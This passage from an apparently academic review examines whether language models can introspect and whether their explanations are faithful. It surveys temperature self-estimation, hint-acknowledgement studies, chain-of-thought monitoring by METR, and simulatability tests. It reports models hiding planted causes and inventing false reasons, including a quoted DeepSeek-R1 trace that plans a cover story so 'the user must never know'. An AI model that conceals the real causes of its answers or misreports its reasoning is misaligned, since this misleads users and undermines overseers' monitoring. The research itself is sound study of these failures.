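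Finally, before or while it reports a state, the network must register that it is in that state (metacognitive representation). Lindsey imagines an experimenter who asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that push it towards the word "love". The model might begin "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and then add "love" because of the stimulation, without having recognised anything beforehand. He acknowledges that his experiments give only indirect evidence on this condition.

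Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that introspection requires both privileged access to internal states and second-order computation, which uses representations of the network's other representations. Access alone is not enough, because everything a model does involves internal states, and nobody thinks it introspects when it classifies the sentiment of a review. They also describe a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could be reliable and would have direct access to the activations, but it would not represent its own state as a state. Accurate reports alone cannot establish second-order computation, because a simpler mechanism might produce the same reports. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models could detect a disturbance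 in their activations without reliably identifying its content, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

Singh and colleagues aim this criticism at the claim that models have a dedicated capacity for inspecting their hidden states. They say that other views, on which people know their own minds through the same inferences they apply to others, are easier to satisfy. So part of their disagreement with Comșa and Shanahan is about which human ability "introspection" should refer to, which no experiment on a language model can settle.

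### A model judges its own temperature

The definitions conflict over Comșa and Shanahan's positive example, which concerns sampling temperature. A model can only work out its temperature from the text it has written, unless someone tells it the setting.

One experiment set the temperature of Gemini 1.0 Pro, which can range from 0 to 2, to either 0.5 or 1.5. When asked only to estimate its temperature, the model usually answered that it didn't have one. With a better prompt, the model wrote a short sentence about elephants, then a paragraph on whether the temperature was high or low given that sentence, and finally the single word HIGH or LOW. At 0.5 it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, described this as simple and factual, and answered LOW. At 1.5 it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered HIGH.

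The temperature influenced the style of the sentence, and the model reasoned about that style to produce its report. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection. They use the exchanges to illustrate a concept, not to measure accuracy, and note that the model sometimes judged wrongly. Zakharova compares the model to a person who writes a paragraph about elephants, rereads it, and concludes from its confused style that the writer must have been anxious. The conclusion may well be right, but a stranger who read the paragraph could have reached it too.

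Song and colleagues tested what influences models' answers in this task. The original Gemini models were no longer available, so the researchers used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. They asked for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft). Three runs of each combination gave 567 responses per model. All four models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. Three of them also reported a high temperature more often for the imaginary animals than for elephants.

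This is poor reasoning even as an inference from the text. The prompt called for a crazy sentence, so the sentence's craziness was weak evidence about the temperature.

In their second experiment, Song and colleagues tested whether the model that wrote each sentence could judge its own temperature better than other models could, as it should if it had privileged access. They used sentences generated at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above. They took the writing model's verdict from its original response, then showed the sentence and a description of the original request to all four models and asked each for a verdict. The writing model did no better than the others, and no type of judge beat chance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on what happens within models, lists this among the negative results on privileged access. It concludes that such access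 is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

If every judge scores at chance, the test cannot show which one has better information. Judges that follow the adjective in the prompt should also score near chance, since about half of the crazy sentences came from low temperatures. The scores therefore do not support the statement by Aoki and colleagues, who recount the experiment, that an outside model can infer the temperature. The model that wrote the sentences was also at a disadvantage, because it judged them at the temperature being tested while the other judges ran at temperature 0.

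In principle, a writer does have an advantage. Suppose the temperature is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, and the network gives "coffee" a probability of 0.9 and "tea" 0.1 before the temperature takes effect. At 0.5 the sampler then draws "tea" about 1% of the time, and at 1.5 about 19% of the time. If "tea" comes out,

$$P(\text{high} \mid \text{tea}) = \frac{0.188}{0.188 + 0.012} \approx 0.94.$$

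An outsider who doesn't know the 0.9 and 0.1 cannot do this calculation, but the late layers of the model that wrote the text may hold traces of them. The experiment gave no sign that the models used such information.

A fresh copy of the model that wrote the output would have the same advantage if it read the same text. If that copy counts as a third party, no model can ever have privileged access, because the copy can do whatever the original does with the same amount of computation. The definition therefore works only if the third party is a different system, such as one of the other models in the experiment.

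### Whether inference from the text is a lesser thing

Lindsey's internality condition excludes the temperature case, but he calls the ability to read one's own outputs "important and useful in practice". A model that reads its own outputs can also be reasoning about their real causes, because some of those causes, such as the café's note, are in the text.

To count as reasoning, an explanation should at least change with the evidence. If the staff delete the note and the assistant still says "Coffee", its explanation should no longer mention surplus stock. If they add a line about the opening hours, the explanation should not cite it. An assistant that passes these checks is using its context, though it may still pick the wrong cause.

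The assistant can infer only what the text supports, and an evaluator with the full transcript can make the same inferences. Song and colleagues are therefore right that the assistant's inference gives such an evaluator nothing new. But the customer has neither a transcript nor an evaluator. How often the assistant's explanations are correct matters to the customer, and a correct inference is as useful as a correct introspective report.

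It is also debatable whether a model's own writing should count as external. The strict rule confines introspection to a single forward pass, because once a token has entered the context, it is hard to separate what the model knows directly about its state from what it infers from the token. One objection is that this builds a measurement problem into the definition. Another is that a single pass allows only a little thinking, and human reflection has no comparable limit. Experiments that replaced written reasoning with meaningless dots also suggest that models can carry a computation across many tokens without using the tokens' content.

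Comparisons with people give reasons both for and against counting reasoning about one's own output as introspection. Suppose someone asks a man whether he knows where a dish is. He says "Cupboard", hears himself say it, and concludes that he must know. This seems different from consulting his memory, and it gives him no advantage over the person listening. But if scientists discovered that people can introspect only with the help of tiny tongue movements, few would conclude that people had never introspected.

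Comșa and Shanahan take a permissive view, pointing out that a model could reason about temperature in a hidden chain of thought, which they liken to a person's inner monologue. Song and colleagues answer that hiding the text makes no practical difference, since a third party could prompt the model and assess the result in the same way. A more direct check is to give an observer the written reasoning and see whether they can predict the model's final answer. If they can, the model has no private advantage that matters for that answer, whether or not the written reasoning counts as part of its mind.

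### The standards applied to the café

Suppose two versions of the café's assistant give the same correct explanation: "The note about surplus coffee made that answer more likely." One infers this from the visible text. The other, which is hypothetical, traces the note's effect through cached results from the original computation. The inference fails Lindsey's conditions even if internality is set aside, because the assistant would write the same sentence if the note had not affected the answer.

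| Standard | Inferred from the text | Traced through the cache |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: names what caused the output | Met, as far as the explanation goes | Met, as far as the explanation goes |
| Comșa and Shanahan: accurate, with a causal link from state to report | Doubtful, since the word "Coffee" is the only link to the original computation | Met |
| Song and colleagues: more reliable than any equally cheap outside method | Not met, since another reader of the text can do as well | Met only if it is right more often than such a reader |
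| Lindsey: accuracy, grounding, internality, metacognitive representation | Accurate but not grounded | Accurate, grounded and internal; metacognitive representation needs separate evidence |
| Zakharova: a persisting subject that cannot mistake whose state it is | Not met | Not met, since the cache would be the same if somebody else had typed "Coffee" |

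## Experiments that plant a cause in the text and ask for the reason

With an ordinary answer, nobody knows in advance which part of the context made the difference, so there is nothing to check an explanation against. Experimenters can get round this by supplying the cause themselves. They give a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, then ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the answer changes to B, they look for the professor in the model's written reasoning. The score is

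$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer where the reasoning credits the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}.$$

Some of these switches have nothing to do with the hint. Suppose 20% of answers switch to B with the hint, and 3% would switch on a rerun without it (these figures are invented). Then about 15% of the switches would have happened anyway, and reasoning that leaves out the professor may be accurate in those cases. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, replaces the multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems that have whole-number answers, so a lucky guess is very unlikely. *CRoS* (2026) uses open-ended questions for the same reason.

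In most of these experiments, researchers read the model's chain of thought rather than asking it why it answered as it did. The results therefore bear directly on the model's stated reasoning, and only indirectly on the explanation a customer gets by asking afterwards.

### How often models name the hint

Turpin and colleagues made the design well known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to the post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they built sets of similar prompts that differed in one biasing feature. The feature affected the final answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned it.

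In the same year, Lanham and colleagues edited the reasoning itself in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut it short, paraphrased it or added mistakes, and checked whether the answer changed. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied greatly from task to task, and also with model size. A model with 13 billion parameters depended on its reasoning more than smaller and larger models in the same family, as *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* recounts. These tests measure dependence on the reasoning rather than acknowledgement of a planted cause, so a model that can answer an easy question without writing anything down will score badly even if what it writes is accurate.

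*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) applied the hint design to models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so the omissions were not simply due to a lack of space.

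These figures for Chen and colleagues come from *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which extended the test to 12 models with openly available weights. Young gave each model 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The five hints that added text produced 10,276 switches, which Young assessed with two methods. One used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other searched for telltale phrases and passed only the unmatched cases to a panel of three other models.

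| What the hint told the model | Switches | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
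| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint is the most acknowledged hint by the phrase search but the second least acknowledged by Claude's judgments. A likely reason is that a model can write "the professor says B", then argue for B from the chemistry. The phrase search counts that as an acknowledgement, but a judge checking whether the answer depended on the hint may not. Claude's criterion is closer to what matters here because a faithful explanation has to identify the hint as a cause of the answer, although Young did not check Claude's verdicts against human labels.

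Acknowledgement also varied widely between models. By Claude's judgement, it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference. In Young's figures, Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by phrase search but seventh by Claude's judgement, although he writes that the ranking of models is stable across the two methods. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost double the figure from Chen and colleagues. To explain the gap, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the judging differed. A single percentage for a model's faithfulness therefore means little without the wording of the hint and the test for acknowledgement.

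All five hints were in the context, and the models could read each equally well, so the differences in acknowledgement must come from something else. Young proposes that training encourages models to flag stolen answers and rigged graders, and that admitting deference to an authority conflicts with training towards independent reasoning. He did not test this, but he cites a study by Cornish and Rogers that found a similar asymmetry. On logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2%.

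Young also compared the reasoning with the reply a user would see. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in the reasoning in about 87.5% of cases and in the reply in about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young calls this suppression, which seems too strong, because the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer and didn't ask for an explanation. Still, a user who sees only the reply usually won't learn about the hint.

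### A reason planted in the model's own reasoning

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a form of prefill to plant the cause in the model's chain of thought, then asked the model to explain its answer.

Researchers wrote 50 requests for lists, such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century." For each request, one item appeared in nearly every list, such as Einstein in this example. The researchers then inserted a reason to leave that item out into the model's reasoning, written in the first person as though the model had thought of it, and the model continued from there and wrote its list. Each request had an extreme reason, which expressed hatred of humans, and a plausible one, for example that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name or that Coca-Cola's marketing had links to unhealthy sugar consumption.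 For each request, each of three models produced 100 lists without an insertion, 100 with the extreme reason and 100 with the plausible one, for a total of 45,000 lists.

The model was then asked, "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?", with the relevant name in place of Einstein's. An answer counted as disclosure if it gave the substance of the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own. Another language model classified the answers and agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 93.6% of a sample of 500.

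| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item in the list, nothing inserted | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Item in the list, extreme reason | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Item in the list, plausible reason | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Disclosure, extreme reason | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Disclosure, plausible reason | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

The first three rows show that the reasoning text has a large effect on the answer, at least when it contains an explicit instruction. The request was the same throughout, so the inserted reason must have caused the drop. The models usually explained the omission in some other way, for example by saying that Einstein did his main work before the 20th century. That is false, since his great papers date from 1905 and 1915, and it doesn't explain why he appears in over 99% of the lists when nothing is inserted.

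The disclosure rates may be somewhat too low. Hao and colleagues write in one place that they asked the question when the item was missing from the list, and in another that they asked it after all 30,000 lists with an insertion. If they asked it every time, some questions had a false premise, because DeepSeek-R1 still included the item in 43.6% of its lists after a plausible reason. Its true rate could then be as high as 35.3/56.4, or about 63%, if every disclosure came from the other 56.4% of lists. The same correction raises its rate for extreme reasons only from 5.1% to 6.9%, and the Qwen models' rates for such reasons by at most about five points, so disclosure of extreme reasons is low either way.

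### Whether the model could still read it

How to interpret these rates depends on what was in the context when the model was questioned. If the software had deleted the earlier reasoning, as some services do, the model's failure to name the inserted reason would be unsurprising.

The appendices print two complete conversations with DeepSeek-R1, and both show the inserted text in the earlier turn. In at least one run, the model's reasoning shows that this text was still in its input when it was questioned. That reasoning mentions a "decision to exclude Einstein purely out of personal resentment toward humanity", which a model given only a list of scientists and a question about Einstein would almost certainly not have produced. The new reasoning in the other conversation never mentions the hatred, so it would read much the same if the text had been missing.

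The disclosures are further evidence that the models could still see the inserted text during the follow-ups. Qwen3-235B gave the substance of the plausible reason in 70.9% of cases, which it could hardly have done by guessing across 50 different reasons. The evidence is weaker for Qwen3-8B, since it rarely disclosed anything and some plausible reasons (such as sugar in Coca-Cola) are easy to guess. Hao and colleagues never state that the inserted text remained in all 30,000 follow-ups, but it probably did, since they describe a single procedure.

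If the text remained in the context, the model could find the correct explanation by reading it. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether models will report a cause that is in their context, and is weak evidence about whether they can introspect.

### Why a model might not mention it

Hao and colleagues conclude that the models conceal the influence. The conversation in which DeepSeek-R1 recalled its "resentment" seems to support this. In its reasoning, the model then writes "I can't reveal that irrational bias", plans a cover story about the dates of Einstein's work, and adds that "the user must never know". Its reply leaves out the cause it had written down in its reasoning.

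But the experimental setup encouraged concealment. In both printed conversations, the system prompt tells the model that its thinking is private and that the user cannot see it without permission. The insertion is also longer than the examples in the main text, and it includes the statement that leaving out Einstein is "not the user's request, but my own decision". A model that continues this text is continuing the thoughts of someone who hates humans and has been promised privacy, and secrecy fits that character. The experiment does not show how the same model would treat reasons it had produced itself. Hao and colleagues do not report the obvious control, which would be to repeat the experiment without the line about privacy.

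Qwen3-235B disclosed 70.9% of the plausible reasons but only 17.9% of the extreme ones. This gap looks like reluctance to repeat hateful material, which most developers train into their models. A model with such training might avoid telling a user that it left out Einstein because it hates humans, even if that is an accurate account of its transcript. Training may also have taught the models not to discuss their private reasoning, but that would reduce disclosure of every kind of reason, so it explains the gap less well.

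The models may instead have treated the inserted text as somebody else's. An outburst in capital letters is unlike what a model normally writes, so the model would assign it a low probability and could reasonably decline to present it as its own motive. Both this and reluctance would lower disclosure of the extreme reasons, so the difference between the two kinds of reason can't be used to tell the explanations apart. The printed conversations show no sign that the model disowned the text. DeepSeek-R1 refers to the omission as its own preference, and in one conversation it even reports satisfaction. Experiments on whether models recognise inserted text, discussed below, test the idea more directly. Even a model that disowned the text could have answered faithfully by reporting that its reasoning contained a strange instruction and that it had followed it.

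A smaller comparison suggests that the location of the cause matters. Hao and colleagues placed an extreme reason for omitting Abraham Lincoln from a list of presidents in three different parts of DeepSeek-R1's context. When the reason was in the user's message, the model explained that the user had told it to leave Lincoln out. When the reason was in the system prompt or in the model's reasoning, the model talked about historical criteria. So the model can name a planted cause when the user evidently already knows it. These are single examples, though, and the user's message is also the only one of the three places where naming the cause doesn't make the assistant look bad.

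### The activation evidence for deception

Hao and colleagues also examined Qwen3-8B's activations while it explained its omissions. Earlier work had found directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits, by comparing the activations when a model shows a trait with those when it doesn't. Hao and colleagues measured how closely Qwen3-8B's activations aligned with three such directions (sycophantic, evil and dishonest). The highest values were 0.56 for sycophantic, 0.44 for evil and 0.41 for dishonest. From this they conclude that non-disclosure reflects a structured process inside the model, and their abstract describes directions related to sycophancy and deception as "strongly activated".

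The numbers do not support so strong a claim. Each is the maximum over the 50 omitted items, which can be large even if the typical value is small. More importantly, Hao and colleagues report no comparison with truthful explanations. A response that opens with "That's an excellent question" might align with a sycophancy direction whatever follows. One could test whether the pattern is specific to deception by comparing the disclosures with the fabrications, or by asking an unaltered model why it left out a scientist it rarely includes. The data for the first comparison already existed, since Qwen3-8B disclosed 14.2% of the plausible reasons. Dishonesty, the trait most relevant to the claim, also had the lowest of the three values.

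### A tool that does nothing

Some explanations refer to the model's present state, as when an assistant says it changed its approach because it was stuck or frustrated. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested whether such reports change when only the wording around the model changes. Szeider had GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 submit data to a system that rejected every submission with a new complaint. With each action, the model had to describe its state in a few words and rate its discomfort from 1 to 7.

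In one condition the model also had a tool presented as a way to reset its "internal processing state" and recommended for use when strain was high. The tool only returned a message that the reset was complete. In the control condition the extra tool was presented only as a way to check the system's status. After the supposed reset, the ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points, with drops ranging from 0.38 for GPT-5.1 to 1.52 for Gemini. After the status check they fell by at most 0.57. None of the study's 200 runs completed the task.

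Szeider then tested the tool's description separately from its message. The description alone, with a neutral message, reproduced the whole effect (a drop of 1.29). He also told the models that the language about strain was cosmetic and that they should report only on task progress. Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell after the reset. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely to judge the effect.

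Timing could explain part of the drop. The description included an instruction to use the reset when strain was high, and a high rating tends to be followed by a lower one whatever happens in between. The status check had no such instruction, so it is an imperfect control. But timing can't easily explain why discomfort rose less over whole sessions when the reset tool was available (by 1.26 points instead of 2.78 for Grok).

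Szeider argues that a faithful report should not change while the state it describes stays the same. The task stayed the same, but the context now included a description of relief, and new text changes a transformer's activations. The models may therefore have written ratings to fit the description, or they may have accurately reported an internal state that the description had altered. Szeider compares the second possibility to a placebo, which can reduce a patient's pain, so that the patient's report of less pain is true. His data don't show which explanation is right. Either way, the rating is poor evidence of how the task is going. If an agent says it feels more confident after a "calibration" step, the step's encouraging name may be the only reason.

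### What an omission proves

Most of the hint studies count reasoning as unfaithful if it leaves out a hint that changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that this confuses an unfaithful account with an incomplete one. The computation behind an answer is spread over many parts of the network, and any short verbal account has to leave things out. They claim only that omitting a hint doesn't prove a chain of thought unfaithful, not that all chains of thought are faithful.

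The usual result held for three small models, three sets of questions and three kinds of hint. At least 80% of the switched answers came with reasoning that did not mention the hint. Other tests on the same cases examined whether the reasoning affected the answers. One test replaced the entire chain of thought with an ellipsis. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings and 60% in one, so the reasoning had some effect on the answers. Another test trained the model to unlearn single steps of its reasoning. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the cases contained a step whose removal changed the answer.

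Zaman and Srivastava next asked what would happen if the model had more chances to explain itself. They sampled up to 128 chains of thought per question and estimated the probability that at least one of $k$ samples mentions the hint. If $c$ of $n$ switched samples mention it, the estimate for one question is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

For the professor hint, Gemma-3-4b reached nearly 0.9 with 16 samples, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. More samples made little difference for hints in metadata or in black squares that marked the answer. The researchers read the rise with more samples as a sign that the missing hints mostly reflected incompleteness.

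This inference is weak, because the chance of at least one mention rises with the number of samples whatever the cause. If each sample has a 10% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or 81%, regardless of why the other 90% leave it out. The flat curves need no special explanation either, since a chance of 0.2% per sample gives only 3% after 16. A customer who asks a question once gets only one sample, so the chance per sample is the one that applies to them. The number of samples also doesn't show whether a single explanation was too short to include the mention. The evidence from Chen and colleagues points against that possibility, and Young found no consistent relation between the typical length of a model's reasoning and its rate of acknowledgement.

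Their last argument is better, and the café shows how it works. Suppose the assistant reasons before it answers. Without the note about surplus coffee it writes "both drinks are popular", and with the note it writes "coffee has the richer flavour". An experimenter can mix the two cases, pairing either reasoning text with either version of the context. The direct effect of the note is the change in the probability of "coffee" when the note appears but the reasoning stays as it was:

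$$p(\text{coffee} \mid \text{note, "popular"}) - p(\text{coffee} \mid \text{no note, "popular"}).$$

The indirect effect is the change when the note is absent but the reasoning is the one it led to:

$$p(\text{coffee} \mid \text{no note, "flavour"}) - p(\text{coffee} \mid \text{no note, "popular"}).$$

Suppose the probability is 0.40 at the starting point, 0.55 with the note added and 0.70 with the flavour reasoning substituted. The direct effect is then 0.15 and the indirect effect 0.30. Zaman and Srivastava found indirect effects above zero for the professor hint in all three small models, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. This is good evidence that the reasoning influenced the answer rather than being added after the model had settled on one.

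However, it does not make the reasoning a faithful account of the answer. In the example, the sentence about flavour did raise the probability of "coffee", but the assistant wrote it because of the note, and a customer who reads it won't learn about the surplus. A rationalisation can influence the answer without revealing why it was written. The ellipsis test has the same limitation, since an answer can depend heavily on a false reason.

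Later papers still use hint acknowledgement. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) accepts that omitting a hint makes an explanation incomplete, but treats incompleteness as one kind of unfaithfulness, much as Barez and colleagues did when they made completeness a condition. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) requires the prompt to influence the answer through the reasoning. If a hint changes the answer but barely changes the reasoning, the paper regards it as a shortcut around the reasoning. The café's assistant would do fairly well by that standard, since two thirds of the effect in the example passes through the reasoning, but it would still have misled the customer. A chain of thought perhaps need not list its causes, because the model writes it to reach an answer. A reply to "why?", however, is meant to explain the answer, so it fails if it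 leaves out the main cause and offers another.

METR approached the dispute in terms of safety monitoring, which aims to catch bad behaviour and doesn't need a complete account. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B mathematics problems too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. Some clues were trivial, such as a line stating the answer. Others took several steps to decode, and the models could not use them without written reasoning. In 21,272 runs with the harder clues, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

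Some false accounts meet this relaxed standard. METR gives the example of a model that claims to have seen the clue's arithmetic in a dream and then works through it correctly. A monitor can see what the model computed, but a user who asked where the numbers came from would get a false answer.

METR also tested whether another model, OpenAI's o3, could detect the use of a clue from the reasoning and the answer, without seeing the clue. It detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs without one. If only one run in a hundred involved a clue, about four flags in five would be false alarms. It did almost as well with trivial clues, which the models often failed to acknowledge. Detection may have been easier than these results suggest, because the problems were too hard for the models, and a correct number at the end of a failed derivation looks suspicious.

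The café's note is a trivial clue in this sense, since a model can get from surplus coffee to the answer "coffee" without writing out any steps. If the model instead justifies its answer by flavour, that argument also contains no failed derivation that might reveal the note's influence.

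## Experiments that test an explanation against the model's other answers

A true account of why the café's assistant said "Coffee" should also help someone predict what it would say if the circumstances changed slightly. If the note about surplus coffee was decisive, a note about surplus tea should make the assistant more likely to say "Tea". If the reason was flavour, the answer should stay the same. Experimenters can therefore test an explanation without planting a cause in the text. They show the explanation to an observer, who predicts the model's answer to an altered question, and then check the prediction by putting that question to the model.

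Suppose the assistant answers "Tea" 80% of the time when the note mentions surplus tea. An observer who believes the surplus explanation predicts tea and is right 80% of the time, while one who believes the flavour explanation predicts coffee and is right 20% of the time. Other changes reveal less. If the staff change the opening hours, both observers predict coffee and are usually right. If the staff delete the note, "coffee" becomes less likely, but an observer can't infer from the surplus explanation whether its probability will fall below half.

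The observer also needs to make a prediction without the explanation, for comparison. An observer who can read the note might guess its influence from the answer alone, in which case even a true explanation adds nothing. Researchers call the improvement in prediction from seeing the explanation "simulatability gain", because the observer is trying to simulate the model. A gain of zero can mean that the explanation is false or that it is true but obvious.

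### Explanations from 18 models

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this test on 18 models, from the tiny Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Six of their seven datasets are tables of records about people, such as patients, employees and bank customers. The researchers turned each record into a short description with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the patient has heart disease or the employee is likely to leave. The altered question used another record that differed in at most two features. The seventh dataset, Moral Machines, contains dilemmas in which a self-driving car must kill one of two groups. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of questions.

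Five language models served as observers. They saw the original question, the model's answer and the altered question, and made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. If $A_0$ is their accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ their accuracy with it, the normalised simulatability gain is

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

For GPT-5.2, the observers' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, a gain of 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, so the NSG is 34.7%. On balance, the explanations removed about a third of the observers' errors. A negative NSG would mean that the explanations caused more errors than they removed.

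All 18 models had a positive overall score, from 11.0% for Qwen3-0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Gemma 3 4B is a small model, but it outscored every GPT, Claude and Gemini model in the study. Larger Qwen models did better than smaller ones, but size made no clear difference among the proprietary models. Mayne and colleagues also found that, for the Qwen models, the explanation in the reply was a better guide to the model's other answers than the chain of thought, even though the chain of thought was on average more than five times as long.

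Some results were much worse than the averages. Across models, the NSG was 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 answered that the car should continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the sexes, it answered that the car should swerve into the men. Based on the stated principle, the observers had expected it to keep the car on course.

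Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predicted wrongly after reading it. By this definition, 5.8% of explanations from Gemini 3 Flash and 15.1% from Qwen3-0.6B were highly misleading. The label is too strong, because the definition doesn't require any observer to have predicted correctly before reading the explanation. Observers also can't avoid some errors, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. But an observer who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would reach an NSG of 77.8%, while the real observers reached 35.6%. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

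### Explanations borrowed from other models

A higher score doesn't have to come from the content of the explanation. Without an explanation, the observers predicted too often that the model's answer would change. They made this mistake in 17% to 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, depending on the observer. With an explanation, the range was 12% to 20%. Any argument that makes the original answer look well founded might lead an observer to predict fewer changes, whether or not the argument is true.

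To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. They used the top three models in each family and averaged the NSG.

| Family whose answers the observers predicted | Its own explanations | Explanations from other families | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
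| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

A model's own explanations were better than borrowed ones in every family, and the confidence intervals for the difference exclude zero. But borrowed explanations gave roughly nine tenths of the benefit. With a starting accuracy of about 70%, using a model's own explanations instead yields around one extra correct prediction in a hundred.

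One case shows where the advantage can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized the employee's short tenure, while Claude's cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. When the experimenters gave the employee a longer tenure and more education, the two models gave different answers. All five observers predicted the model's answer correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's.

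Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to knowledge about themselves. They point out that the Gemma models, which don't write hidden reasoning before they answer, also show the advantage, so it can't come only from rereading such reasoning. But a simpler account is also possible. A model that associates short service with resignation will tend to predict resignation for new employees, and also to mention short service when asked for reasons. Its explanation can then be a new judgement based on the same association, made without reference to how it reached its prediction.

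The comparison was also harder for the outside models than it seems. They had explained their own answers, and the researchers then applied those explanations to another model's answers. None of them tried to explain that model or saw its answers to other questions. The experiment therefore can't support the paper's claim that self-explanations contain information that nobody could derive from a model's inputs and outputs.

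### When people make the predictions

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) used yes-or-no questions that need some general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. They altered the questions in seven ways, three written by language models and four based on ideas from linguistics, such as changing "Do all birds fly?" to "Do some birds fly?" The explanations came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B.

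With language models as judges, the results resemble those of Mayne and colleagues. Explanations raised a weaker judge's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and a stronger judge's by about 15. In Mayne and colleagues' study, too, the judges that were most accurate without explanations gained least. Chain of thought was again no more useful than a justification written afterwards. The judges first decided whether they could infer an answer at all, so the gains may be very large because explanations made them more willing to guess.

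Hong and Roth also recruited 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers. With the explanation, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or around 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be chance. By the formula above, that is an NSG of about 5%. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5. On one set of questions, which reversed an assumption in the original, they scored 40% even with the explanation, which is worse than random guessing.

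Participants did best when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the altered question. They did badly when it contained a persuasive detail with no bearing on the new answer. For example, one explanation's comparison of mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs led a participant to conclude that the model would judge police officers to be in danger. The human results give much less reason for optimism than the results with model observers. The model judges agreed with the human yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time, so they are a poor substitute for people.

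Mayne and colleagues treat an explanation's predictive value as a measure of its faithfulness, but Hong and Roth treat it as a measure of usefulness and deny that better predictions show that the explanation faithfully describes the decision process.

### Predicting well for the wrong reason

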